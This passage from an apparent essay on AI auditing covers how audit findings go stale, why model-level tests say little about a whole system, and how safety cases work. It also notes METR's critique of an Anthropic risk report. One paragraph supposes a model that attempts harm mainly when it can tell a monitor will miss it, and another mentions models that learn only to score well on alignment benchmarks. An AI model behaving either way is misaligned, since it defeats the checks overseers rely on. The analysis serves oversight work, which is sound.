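After an audit, a provider can change a system's behaviour without changing the model's weights, by giving the model a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users to another model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Yet New York's bias audits remain valid for a year and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for three. The AI Act is more flexible because it requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially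 modified, but the provider will often decide whether a change is substantial.

Brundage and colleagues propose stating the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when an assumption fails. An auditor might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen, and monitor deployed models continuously. Repeating a whole audit after every change would be expensive. A level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a company that repeated it for six major releases a year would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million, which is in the same range as the estimate for continuous access at the higher levels. Continuous monitoring could therefore be better value for companies that update their models often, if auditors can make it work.

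### From a component to a whole system

Even a current and honest finding about a model may reveal little about the system around it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to draw conclusions about the system from the model alone. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when software lets it use tools for hours at a time. Strong controls can also make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe to use. A company may guard its public product well but keep unreleased models on poorly protected servers, where an intruder could steal them.

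Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if the failures are independent. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, harm gets through once in 100,000 tasks. But if the model makes such attempts mainly when it can tell that the monitor will miss them, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. Separate tests of the model and the monitor cannot distinguish these cases.

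A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. Suppose the toy lender wants to show that errors in applicants' data rarely lead to a wrongful automatic approval, meaning one that its own model would have refused on the true data. It could argue as follows:

1. The lender automates an approval only if a verifier has certified it for changes of up to 0.25 in each score. The evidence is a proof.
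2. Document checks keep both scores within 0.25 of the truth in at least 98% of automatic approvals. The evidence is a test on a sample.
3. The verified model makes at least 99.9% of these decisions. The evidence is a cryptographic record.

A wrongful approval requires claim 2 or claim 3 to fail, so the share of wrongful approvals is at most 2% + 0.1% = 2.1%. Adding the rates is valid even if the failures are related. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the document checks, so the lender should spend its money on improving them. A better proof would gain nothing. The argument does not establish that the lender's policy is good, which would need a separate claim and different evidence.

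Claims about advanced AI are harder to break down because nobody has reliable failure rates to use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not usually make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. They report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

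Outsiders can still find weak steps in an argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR criticized the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and considered the results weak evidence about the overall level of risk. It also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic had set out its reasoning. It would have had much less to challenge in a list of benchmark scores.
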